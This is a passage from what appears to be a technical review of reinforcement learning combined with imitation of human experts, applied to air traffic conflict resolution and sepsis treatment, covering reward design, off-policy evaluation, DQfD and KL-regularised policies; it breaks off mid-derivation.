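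Designers can separate some of these explanations by changing one circumstance at a time, for instance by moving the crossing away from the sector boundary to see whether the controllers still turn the westbound aircraft. They can also ask the controllers to explain their decisions. Much of what is known about the reasons for the decisions in Guleria's data comes from what the controllers told him afterwards. He later had controllers choose between their own solutions and the models' predictions, which tests preference more directly than the original records do.

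## Defining a better decision and searching for it

A model that copies a controller will almost never advise something she has not done. If her records contain no small turns made several minutes earlier than usual, training pushes the probability of such a turn towards zero, whether the turn is a bad idea or she never thought of it. A reinforcement learner can try the turn in a simulator and receive a score for it.

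### One step of Q-learning

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every situation, and corrects the estimate each time it tries the action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward that followed action *a*, *s′* is the situation it led to, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action available in *s′*. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate from this attempt and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate.

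The example of aircraft A and B now has new invented figures, but the reward is still minus one for each extra mile and minus two for each instruction. The controller usually turns B behind A with a late, sharp turn. This adds three miles and takes two instructions, one to turn B off its route and one to bring it back, so its value is −7. The learner estimates the value of a small early turn at −10, which is little more than a guess at this stage.

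The learner tries the early turn. B receives one instruction and flies one extra mile before the next decision, so *r* is −3. The best action is then to send B back to its route, which the learner values at −3 for another instruction and another mile. With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, the new estimate is

$$-10+0.5\,[-3+(-3)-(-10)]=-8$$

If the next two attempts have the same result, the estimate rises to −7 and then −6.5. The early turn now scores better than the controller's usual solution, and further attempts will bring its estimate close to −6.

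To discover this, the learner has to try the early turn often enough, so designers usually make it act at random some of the time. In one of the agents that Nunes and colleagues specified for MAHALO, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% during training.

The early turn is one point better on a reward that counts miles and instructions. The reward leaves out how far ahead anyone can reliably predict the conflict, which might be why the controller waits.

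### MAHALO's two optima

MAHALO's optimiser used a Q-learning agent to adjust the settings of a conventional conflict-resolution algorithm called modified voltage potential (MVP). MVP treats aircraft rather like electric charges, with other aircraft repelling the one it is steering and the destination attracting it. The agent mainly adjusted the separation distance to aim for and the look-ahead time, which determines how early MVP turns the aircraft. Nunes and colleagues considered this a good middle ground between a fixed algorithm and a pure reinforcement learner. It leaves the agent much less to learn, but the agent can only find solutions that MVP produces at one of the available settings.

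The agent had two goals, to avoid a loss of separation (aircraft passing closer than the permitted minimum) and to keep aircraft near their planned paths. Westin and colleagues used the same two conflicts in Italy and Sweden, but the optimised advice was very different:

| Optimised advisory | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Target CPA, aircraft crossing at 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | 10.7 nautical miles |
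| Target CPA, aircraft crossing at 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | 10.5 nautical miles |
| Time of the advice, from the start of the scenario | 20 seconds | 96–114 seconds |

Westin and colleagues attribute the change to the options they gave the agent, such as look-ahead times and CPAs. The goals they describe were the same in both countries.

On those goals, the Swedish advice looks worse. If two aircraft are flying at the same speed on course to collide, turning one of them by an angle δ when they are a distance *R* apart makes them pass at

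$$\text{CPA}=R\,\sin(\delta/2)$$

Suppose the aircraft are 50 miles apart when the early advice comes and 40 miles apart when the late advice comes. An early turn of about 15 degrees then makes them pass 6.6 miles apart, and a late turn of about 31 degrees makes them pass 10.7 miles apart. Both turns prevent a loss of separation, but the late turn takes the aircraft further off its path. The most likely explanation is that the agent in Sweden could not choose the earlier, tighter solution.

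"Optimal" here therefore means the best score the agent found among the options its designers gave it. This matters for interpreting the experiment because controllers in the two countries responded differently to "optimal" advisories, but the advisories themselves also differed between the countries. Westin and colleagues also point out that what is optimal depends partly on the user's preferences. A controller who likes to leave ten miles between aircraft may consider 6.6 miles too tight, even if it is legal and saves fuel.

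### What the reward leaves out

MAHALO's two goals don't include the controller's workload. Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has shown that a policy can issue many instructions when its reward doesn't penalise them. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer two simulated aircraft along their routes for 30 minutes. Every six seconds it could turn one of them by 10 degrees or do nothing. The reward favoured staying near the middle of the route and leaving the sector at the right point. The policy issued an average of 113 instructions per run, often turning an aircraft left and right to keep it centred.

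The researchers then added a penalty that resets to one point after each instruction and fades to zero over a minute. A single instruction adds about 5.5 points in total, before weighting. Two instructions a minute apart add 11, while two in a row add only 6.5, because the second resets the penalty before most of the first instruction's penalty has accumulated. The policy learned to wait and then give its instructions in bursts, and the average fell to 14.5.

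A burst might still consist of seven consecutive commands to turn right 10 degrees. The researchers addressed this with *action-stacking*, which holds the aircraft still in the software, updates the commanded heading and queries the policy again. It adds up identical turns until the policy chooses to do nothing or switches to the other aircraft. The pilot then gets one instruction to turn right 70 degrees, as a controller would give it. This halved the average again, to 7.2.

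Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. Carvell and colleagues compared the stacked policy with one that could choose any turn up to 90 degrees, in ten-degree steps, after the same amount of training. In 100 test runs each, aircraft came within five miles of each other once under the stacked policy and nine times under the other. This is good evidence that a small set of actions makes learning easier. But the stacked policy issued 81 instructions per run, or about 41 per aircraft, above the limit of 30 that the designers had included in their reward. They had chosen the reward's weights by trial and error, and the safety term counted for almost seven times as much as the penalty on instructions.

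The safety term also contains a judgement about how much room to leave. For aircraft a distance *d* apart that are predicted to pass at a distance *m*, it is

$$r_{\text{safety}}=\left(\frac{d}{150}-1\right)e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

When the aircraft are 75 miles apart, the penalty at each step is 0.5 if they are heading for a collision, 0.18 if they will pass five miles apart, and 0.01 if they will pass ten miles apart. The policy therefore gains a fair amount by widening the gap from five miles to ten, and almost nothing by widening it further. A steeper curve would have favoured a closer pass.

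Because the penalty applies long before the aircraft meet, it favours courses that will stay safe without further instructions. Controllers learn to work this way from the start. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the course NATS uses to train new controllers and had its instructors grade two programs on three half-hour exercises. One of the programs, Falcon, is an optimiser but not a reinforcement learner. It searches for efficient flight plans by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones.

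Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, yet the assessor graded its safety unsatisfactory because in several situations it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Suppose two aircraft will pass six miles apart only if one of them turns in two minutes. That plan works in the simulator but fails if the pilot misses the call. Falcon also tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn. The other program, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts. After revisions, it passed in every area except safety.

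Two prototypes and three exercises are too few to show how optimisers perform in general. The grading seems reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored 19 runs by trainees and programs, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Instructors can evidently recognise good technique, although nobody has managed to define it as a reward.

Some of a controller's apparent inefficiency may therefore be sound practice. The extra miles in a wide turn may protect against wind, a slow pilot or a failed radio, or they may be pure habit. Designers could find out which by simulating her solution and the optimiser's under many different conditions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Project Bluebird program, which tests each plan against changes in wind, delayed responses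 and 15 minutes without communication. So far the researchers have tried Mallard only in simplified scenarios. If the controller's wide turn stays safe in more simulations than the optimiser's solution, a reward that counts only miles penalises it wrongly.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

A simulator can measure robustness, but Kent and colleagues note that controllers also expect tidy headings, standard traffic flows and manoeuvres that look natural, and that these preferences are very hard to express as a formula. One alternative is to show people pairs of solutions, ask which they prefer, and learn a reward from their answers.

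Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, developed such a method for flying fast jets. It assumes that each flight has a total reward *G* in the judge's mind, and that the judge usually picks the flight with the higher total. The probability of preferring flight *j* to flight *i* is

$$P(j\succ i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(G_i-G_j)/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, a judge comparing the early turn (−6) with the controller's usual turn (−7) would pick the early turn about 73% of the time. The software looks for the reward that best predicts the judge's choices, a reinforcement learner searches for flights that score well on it, and the judge compares the new flights with old ones.

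For decision support, the attraction is that a controller could approve of a solution she would never have produced herself.

Bewley and colleagues expressed the learned reward as a *reward tree*, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. They gave the method 1,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (joining another jet's path, chasing a jet, and approaching a runway). They then scored the learner on a scale where 0 means as good as a learner with access to the true reward and 1 means as bad as random flying. The trees typically scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 on the three tasks. Neural networks, which are harder to read, scored 0.01 or below.

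The judges were computer programs applying formulas, so there was a true reward to compare with. The method coped well when about a fifth of their answers were wrong, but human errors may be less random. The researchers had also made sure that the learner's 30 features included every quantity in the formulas, but a pilot might care about something that none of the features measure. And if a controller always prefers the more familiar of two solutions, the learned reward will favour her habits, and the search will have little room to improve on them.

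### Estimating results from old records

A learner can try a strange turn in a flight simulator without endangering anyone. Medicine has no patient simulator good enough for this, and doctors can't give seriously ill people random treatments to see what happens. Researchers therefore train the learner on records of past treatment. They then use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how patients would have done under the new policy by using records of patients whom doctors treated under a different one.

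A standard method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Let π be the new policy and *b* the doctors' policy, which researchers usually have to estimate by behaviour cloning. If patient *i* had a total reward of $G_i$, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

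Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the new policy would give it to all 100. The 20 treated patients each get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so together they represent all 100. The other 80 get a weight of zero.

With repeated decisions, the usable data can shrink quickly. If the doctors' choices match a fixed policy 90% of the time, about 35% of patients will have had matching treatment for ten decisions in a row. At 50%, about one patient in a thousand will. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the policies that depart most from current practice, which might also offer the largest improvement.

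The other main problem is that the treated patients may differ from the rest in ways the records do not show, and more data would not solve this. If doctors gave the drug to the 20 patients who looked strongest, those patients would probably have done better than the other 80 even without it.

### Reinforcement learning for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became a popular test case because intensive care units record so much data about it. The best-known early system was the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of a later study, Komorowski's team concluded from past records that the system's choices were better on average than those of human clinicians. The team did not treat anyone on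 the system's advice.

Later policies sometimes differed alarmingly from doctors' decisions. The policies in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) consistently recommended vasopressors for patients who were close to death. Doctors had given the drugs to such patients only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Other algorithms and training methods produced similar results, so a quirk of one algorithm is an unlikely explanation, but every version learned from the same kind of records. Some of the doctors may have stopped adding treatment because they no longer expected it to help.

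*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study in this area. It concerns when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors may add when a patient in septic shock is already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. The researchers trained a learner on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to choose each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals.

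In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin at a lower typical norepinephrine dose (0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37) and slightly sooner after the onset of shock (four hours, against five). The rule's total reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the rule.

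The 31 points are hard to interpret. The reward took off 20 points for a death and added one for each hour of survival, three for an improvement in organ function, and one each for improvements in blood pressure, blood lactate and the norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line observes that, counting only the points for survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When the researchers gave all the components other than death equal weight, the learned policy no longer scored better than the doctors. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that small rewards repeated every hour could outweigh the penalty for death. Some earlier work, such as *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), avoided this problem by rewarding only survival, but then the learner gets no feedback until the end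 of a patient's record.

The lower death rate is more meaningful and held up in all the outside datasets, but it comes from comparing patients whose doctors made different choices. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could account for it if that factor were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a ratio of 1.46. Murray and colleagues name plausible factors, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also note that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found at most a small effect on deaths, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials did not test the learned rule, so its timing could still help, but they are a reason to doubt an effect as large as 19%.

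The rule also departed a long way from the doctors' practice. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of all patients would have received it under the rule but did not receive it in practice. The training method makes such departures easy. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a relative of Q-learning that learns from stored records, and The Bottom Line notes that it could select actions no doctor had taken in a given situation, without any penalty. In a simulator, a learner that overestimates an unusual action will try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A learner with only old records can't test the action, so the estimate stays too high and the "max" in the update keeps choosing it. One way to reduce this problem is to add a penalty that keeps the policy near the data.

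*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that can test earlier treatment directly. It assigns 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either a low or a high threshold, equivalent to 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The hospitals switch between the two strategies over time, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it will not test the learned rule's hour-by-hour decisions.

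## Training on human examples first, or on both goals at once

A designer who wants a learner to both imitate people and improve on them must decide how long the human examples should influence training. The examples can serve only as a starting point, so that later training can move the learner away from them. They can stay in the training loss, which then balances imitation against reward. Or the reward itself can include a bonus for acting as a person would.

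### Imitate first, then improve

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned in two stages. Its developers first trained a policy on 30 million examples to predict the moves of expert players (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*). They then used this supervised policy as the starting point for a second one, which they improved with RL (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 survey). The second policy played against earlier versions of itself and earned a reward for winning.

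David Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo, reported that the policy trained with RL won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human games. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead through possible continuations, using a policy to decide which moves were worth exploring. The policy trained on human games guided this search better, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. However, estimates of who would win from a given position were better when they came from the RL policy's games.

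An aid that offers a controller several options could divide the work in the same way, with a human model suggesting the options and a learned value ranking them. The Go result is about playing strength, though, not whether anyone would accept the advice. Human examples also turned out to be unnecessary for strength. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and after three days beat the 2016 program 100 games to 0. It had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does.

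The human style can disappear in the second stage because nothing in the reward refers to people. Suppose the policy is a softmax over scores $z_j$, as in the human models described earlier. A basic RL method called *policy gradient* changes each score by

$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\,(Q_j-\bar Q)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the probability of action *j*, $Q_j$ is its value, $\bar Q$ is the average value of the policy's actions, and η is the step size. Actions that are better than average become more likely, whoever prefers them.

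For example, the controller usually makes a late, sharp turn worth −7, although a small early turn is worth −6. If the human model gives the early turn a probability of 2%, the average value is −6.98. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the early turn's score by only about 0.02. The changes get bigger as the early turn becomes more common, and after about 30 updates the policy chooses it half the time. With a starting probability of 0.01%, this would take about 5,000 updates. Real learning would be slower still, because the learner has to try the early turn to estimate its value.

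Some of the controller's habits can survive this process. If two solutions have the same value, the formula does not push the learner away from the one she prefers. Habits also survive where the learner has hardly tried the alternatives. In both cases, whether a habit survives does not depend on how much she cares about it. A designer could stop training early to keep more of the controller's style, but this would also keep her inefficient turns, not just the preferences that matter to her.

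### The four terms of Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester and colleagues wanted a method for systems that have records of past operation but no accurate simulator. Their algorithm, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), first trains a neural network on the recorded demonstrations alone. The network then starts acting and learns from a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which it never discards. The loss has four terms:

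$$J(Q)=J_{DQ}(Q)+\lambda_1J_n(Q)+\lambda_2J_E(Q)+\lambda_3J_{L2}(Q)$$

The first term, $J_{DQ}$, is the squared difference between the network's current estimate of an action value and the new estimate Q-learning computes from the next reward. DQfD uses one network to pick the best next action and a slightly older copy to value it, which reduces overestimation.

The second, $J_n$, makes the same comparison over ten steps. It sums ten discounted rewards from the record before using an estimate, so information about a good or bad outcome reaches earlier decisions faster.

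The third term is the one that copies the human. For a situation *s* in which the demonstrator chose action $a_E$, the *margin loss* is

$$J_E(Q)=\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\right]-Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l(a_E,a)$ is zero for the demonstrator's own action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the network assigns the demonstrator's action a value at least 0.8 above all the others. If the network correctly estimates the value of the controller's late turn as −7 and the early turn as −6, the loss is (−6 + 0.8) − (−7), or 1.8. Training can reduce this loss by making the first estimate too high or the second too low.

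The last term penalises large network weights to make the network less likely to memorise a small set of demonstrations. Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.00001.

Demonstrations show only what the person did, so without the margin loss, Q-learning would favour untried actions whose estimated values happen to be too high, and it would spread those errors to other situations. Learners trained on old medical records have the same problem. But the margin loss only ranks actions within a situation, so the Q-learning terms are needed to make the values in one situation consistent with those in the next. Without them, the network would be a poor starting point for RL.

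Once the network starts acting, the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, while the Q-learning terms apply to everything. A simplified calculation, using only the first and third terms with equal weights, shows the effect on the human's style. If training uses the controller's late turn and the learner's early turn equally often, the total loss is lowest when the network assigns both turns a value of −6.5. The margin loss has added half a point to the late turn and taken half a point off the early turn, which cancels the early turn's real advantage. If the early turn were two points better, the network would choose it. The margin loss works roughly like a head start for the human's action, which shrinks as the learner gathers more experience of the alternative.

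Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human player played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Over the first million steps of play, DQfD scored better in 41 games than a similar learner without demonstrations, which took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Imitation alone did worse than the player in every game. DQfD eventually beat the player's best recorded score in 14 games.

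The researchers also removed terms from the loss in two games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q-Bert*. Without the margin loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step term lowered the starting scores almost as much.

These are good results for speed and score, but Hester and colleagues did not measure how closely the trained network still played like the human player. In *Road Runner*, learners usually find a way of scoring points that differs greatly from how people play. DQfD scored higher than the learner without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, and about the same after that. This suggests that DQfD also found this way of scoring, even though it kept the player's games in memory throughout.

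### Demonstrations without a controller

MAHALO's plans included a DQfD agent as well as the one that adjusted the settings of a conventional algorithm. Nunes and colleagues planned to pre-train the DQfD agent on demonstrations from a conventional conflict-resolution algorithm rather than from controllers, because the algorithm's demonstrations were easier to generate, so the agent would not have learned any controller's preferences.

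*Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hermans, 2021) tested this kind of agent on conflicts between two aircraft. The agent saw the top half of the solution space diagram and could turn one aircraft by five or ten degrees in either direction, keep its heading, or send it directly to its exit point. At each ten-second step it earned up to one point for flying towards the exit. It lost five points for each turn and 100 for letting the aircraft get too close.

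The demonstrations came from MVP, the conventional algorithm behind MAHALO's optimised advice. Hermans limited MVP to five-degree turns to make the demonstrations clumsy, so that the learner would have something to improve. In the first experiment, he compared an agent pre-trained on 654 recorded steps with one that had no demonstrations. Both solved all the kinds of conflict they had trained on, and the pre-trained agent found shorter routes. However, it had also received 30,000 extra training updates, so the demonstrations may not fully explain the shorter routes.

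The second experiment shows more about style. Hermans gave the agent 458 recorded steps, in which MVP always waited 150 seconds before acting. In a conflict between aircraft crossing at 45 degrees, MVP made six consecutive left turns of five degrees. After pre-training, the agent did the same. After another 40,000 updates that included its own experience, it made two turns of ten degrees and one of five, at a similar time and in the same direction. Its reward was 60.5, compared with MVP's 47.8.

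The improvement came from giving fewer instructions. Using three turns instead of six saved 15 points, more than the whole 12.7-point increase. A controller would probably welcome the change and still recognise the manoeuvre, so the result looks like what designers of a hybrid want.

This result is weaker evidence that demonstrations preserve style than it appears. Hermans chose the 45-degree conflict because the pre-trained agent copied MVP best there. In the 90- and 135-degree conflicts, the agent avoided the other aircraft but had not yet learned to do so MVP's way. During later training, it took a random action only 1% of the time, and its small turns made it hard to find a very different route by chance. The other aircraft was also faster, so passing behind it was more efficient anyway. A better test would use demonstrations that pass in front when the reward favours passing behind,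 then check which way the agent passes after later training.

### One objective for doctors' choices and patients' survival

DQfD compares values, but a designer can also put both imitation and reward into a policy's objective. Wang, He and colleagues (2018) did this to recommend combinations of drugs for hospital patients in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*. They worried that RL alone might recommend treatments very different from doctors' prescriptions, and that imitation alone would copy doctors' mistakes.

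Their system is an *actor-critic*, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, which recommends whether to give each drug. The critic estimates the action value of those recommendations. A third, recurrent network summarises the patient's history, since the latest measurements alone may not show how ill the patient is. The reward is 15 if the patient survives, −15 if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step.

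A weight ε between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two goals, so that the actor is trained to maximise

$$J(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,J_{RL}(\theta)-\varepsilon\,J_{SL}(\theta)$$

where $J_{RL}$ is the reward the critic expects and $J_{SL}$ measures the mismatch with what the doctors prescribed. At ε = 0 the actor ignores the doctors' choices, except through the records the critic learns from. At ε = 1 it only copies them.

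It would be natural to read ε = 0.5 as halfway between the doctors and the optimiser, but an invented example shows that this is wrong. Suppose doctors never give a certain drug to a certain kind of patient, while the critic expects the drug to add *A* points. The actor gives the drug with probability *p*, and the mismatch is the cross-entropy, −ln(1 − *p*). With equal weights, the best probability is

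$$p=1-\frac{1}{A}\quad\text{if }A>1,\qquad p=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

If the drug adds less than one point, the actor never recommends it, just like the doctors. If it adds two points, the actor recommends it half the time, and if it adds ten, 90% of the time. Doubling all the rewards, so that survival earns 30 points and death loses 30, would turn the two-point advantage into four and raise the probability from 50% to 75%, even though nothing about the patients or the doctors has changed. The effect of the weight depends on the scale of the reward, so designers have to choose it by looking at the recommendations it leads to.

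Wang and colleagues contrast their method with earlier robot systems, which trained a cautious "guardian" on expert behaviour and an RL actor separately, then took a weighted sum of their outputs. The sum can be an action that neither one chose, as when a left turn and a right turn average to going straight. Training a single policy on both signals lets each influence what the policy learns from the other.

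They tested the system on MIMIC-3, a public database of intensive care records. They report that it reduced estimated hospital mortality by 4.4% and matched doctors' prescriptions with promising accuracy.

The mortality figure is an estimate from old records and has the same problems as the sepsis results. The imitation term should help with one of them, since a policy that stays close to the doctors' choices has more comparable patients in the records. It helps much less with unrecorded differences between patients, because it only limits how far the actor follows a critic that overestimates a drug. A 4.4% reduction is small enough that a modest bias from such differences could explain it.

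How often a system matches doctors' prescriptions is also a limited measure of conformance. A system can match most of them by getting the routine cases right. Any benefit would come from the remaining cases, where it disagrees with the doctor. The match rate doesn't show whether a doctor would find those recommendations reasonable.

### Rewarding resemblance

A designer can instead keep the learning algorithm unchanged and add points to the reward for solutions that resemble a person's. In the running example, the early turn scores one point more than the controller's late turn. A half-point bonus for matching her would leave the early turn ahead, but a two-point bonus would put the late turn ahead. A solution that departs from her habit has to score higher by more than the bonus to be preferred, and the bonus doesn't shrink with further training.

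Regtuit and colleagues used a reward of this type after clustering had identified a controller's main strategy. *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, by Tran, Pham and colleagues, compared the learner's solution to each conflict with a controller's. They showed one controller 500 simulated conflicts, each involving two aircraft due to pass too close to each other in four to eight minutes, with three others nearby. The controller solved each conflict by dragging a turning point to a new position, while the screen showed continuously whether the new route was safe.

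The learner also chose a turning point, and received the penalty

$$P=\lambda_1C+\lambda_2\lVert N-N_{c}\rVert$$

Here *C* is zero if all the aircraft stay at least the required distance apart and positive otherwise. The second part is the distance between the learner's turning point *N* and the controller's, $N_c$. Tran and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 and $\lambda_2$ to 1.5, so unsafe solutions scored far worse than safe ones that differed from the controller's. Putting safety in the reward avoids the averaging problem, since a point halfway between two safe routes gets a large penalty if it leads to a conflict.

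They trained the learner on 400 of the conflicts and tested it on the other 100. In more than 65 of these, its turning point was within about 10 nautical miles of the controller's. That is a loose standard, because turning points five miles to the left and five miles to the right of the original route are only 10 miles apart but send the aircraft around opposite sides of the conflict. Counting how often the learner and the controller turned the same way would also have been useful.

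Tran and colleagues state that human solutions improved the learner's performance and made it more human-like. Their test gives limited support for the second claim, but they report no learner trained without human solutions to compare its performance with. They also didn't ask the controller whether he would accept the advice.

A more basic limitation is that the penalty leaves out miles, fuel, delay and instructions. The learner gets the lowest possible penalty, zero, by reproducing the controller's safe solution exactly, so a more efficient turn elsewhere would score worse. Tran and colleagues used RL as the training method, but their goal was safe imitation, and the penalty did not reward improving on the controller. Adding a term for extra distance would have made the study a real test of combining the two goals.

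Hermans included both goals in another experiment. One aircraft was crossing the path of a faster one at right angles, so passing behind was the efficient choice. He added a 40-point bonus for passing in front, and after 30,000 updates the agent did so. The bonus was worth as much as eight turn instructions, and Hermans had chosen it to force the preferred solution. The experiment shows that a large enough bonus can preserve a preference that the rest of the reward opposes. It doesn't show how small the bonus could be, or whether the agent would give up the preference if following it became very inefficient.

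Some ways of adding human knowledge to a reward are designed to leave no trace in the final policy. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from situation *s* to *s′* without changing which policy is best. The function Φ can give a high number to any situation the designer likes. If the discount factor γ is 1, the learner gains points on entering a favoured situation and loses the same number on leaving it, so over a whole flight the additions depend only on where it started and ended. A designer could use controllers' solutions this way to speed up learning, but the learner would have no lasting reason to prefer them. Tran and colleagues' penalty and Hermans's bonus do change which policy is best, which is why they can preserve conformance.

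### Data, stability and retained style

The experiments used very different amounts and kinds of human data, and few of them checked carefully for resemblance after training.

| Work | Examples used | Source of the examples | Check on resemblance after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hester and colleagues | 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game | Human player | None reported |
| Hermans, demonstrations | 458 steps in the test of style | Conventional algorithm | Inspection of one conflict |
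| Wang and colleagues | Intensive care records | Doctors | Match with prescriptions |
| Tran and colleagues | 400 conflicts | One controller | Distance between turning points |

Imitating first puts the fewest requirements on later training data. Once the human model exists, the learner can practise on any conflict a simulator can produce, including ones no controller has seen. A similarity reward like the one Tran and colleagues used needs a human solution for every training conflict, which is a lot to collect if each controller is to have a personal aid. Hermans's bonus for passing in front avoids this by describing the preference as a general rule, but someone has to know the rule first.

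DQfD needs few demonstrations to start learning quickly, but they should be consistent. Hermans used MVP partly because controllers vary in how they solve the same conflict, and he notes that DQfD is sensitive to noisy demonstrations. If a controller turns left in one recorded conflict and right in an almost identical one, the margin loss pushes the value of each action to be 0.8 above the other's. Demonstrations from Van Rooijen's more inconsistent participants would have been a hard test for DQfD.

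Training can also be unstable, whatever the source of the style. Hermans rewarded an agent for passing in front of aircraft that could come from either the left or the right. The training loss never settled when the agent made turns of five and ten degrees, probably because one small random turn hardly changes the route, so the agent learns little from trying it. With turns of 15 and 30 degrees, training was steadier, and the agent avoided more conflicts and followed the preference more often. However, larger turns are less suited to personal advice because they reproduce a controller's habits less precisely.

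Hermans also saw agents learn to avoid conflicts and then start having them again. He suggests that the agents' limited memory may have held too few examples of conflicts once they became rare. When he trained an agent to estimate each part of the reward separately, it sometimes predicted a positive score for loss of separation, though that part can only be zero or negative. The agent still steered the aircraft safely, but its estimates would have been a poor basis for telling a controller why one turn was safer than another.

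The similarity reward has the clearest advantage for preserving a controller's style, because resemblance stays part of the goal however long training lasts. A permanent imitation term such as Wang and colleagues' does much the same, though its strength depends on the reward's scale. DQfD's margin loss is less reliable, since it applies only to recorded situations and the learner's own experience can outweigh it. With pre-training alone, nothing in the later training preserves the style.

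No experiment here compared these methods on the same controllers, conflicts and reward, so this ranking is based mostly on how the methods work. A fair comparison would also have to handle conflicts that have no human solution. For these, a human model can estimate what the controller would have done, and the designer can then penalise the learner for departing from the model's probabilities. This departure is usually measured with KL divergence.

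## Penalising distance from human behaviour

In a given situation *s*, the human model *h* and a new policy π each assign a probability to every action *a*. The KL divergence of π from *h* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π moves probability onto actions that people rarely take. A designer can subtract it from the expected action value, so that the learner looks for the policy that maximises

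$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel h)$$

The positive weight β is the number of points of value subtracted for each unit of divergence. It is unrelated to the earlier β, which described a judge's mistakes. When β is very large, the best policy is almost the same as the human model, and as β approaches zero, the best policy picks the action with the highest value.

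### Solving for the best policy

For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{h(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}h(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. It then divides by *Z*, the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

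To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s)}+\beta\ln Z(s)$$

Substituting this for Q in the objective gives

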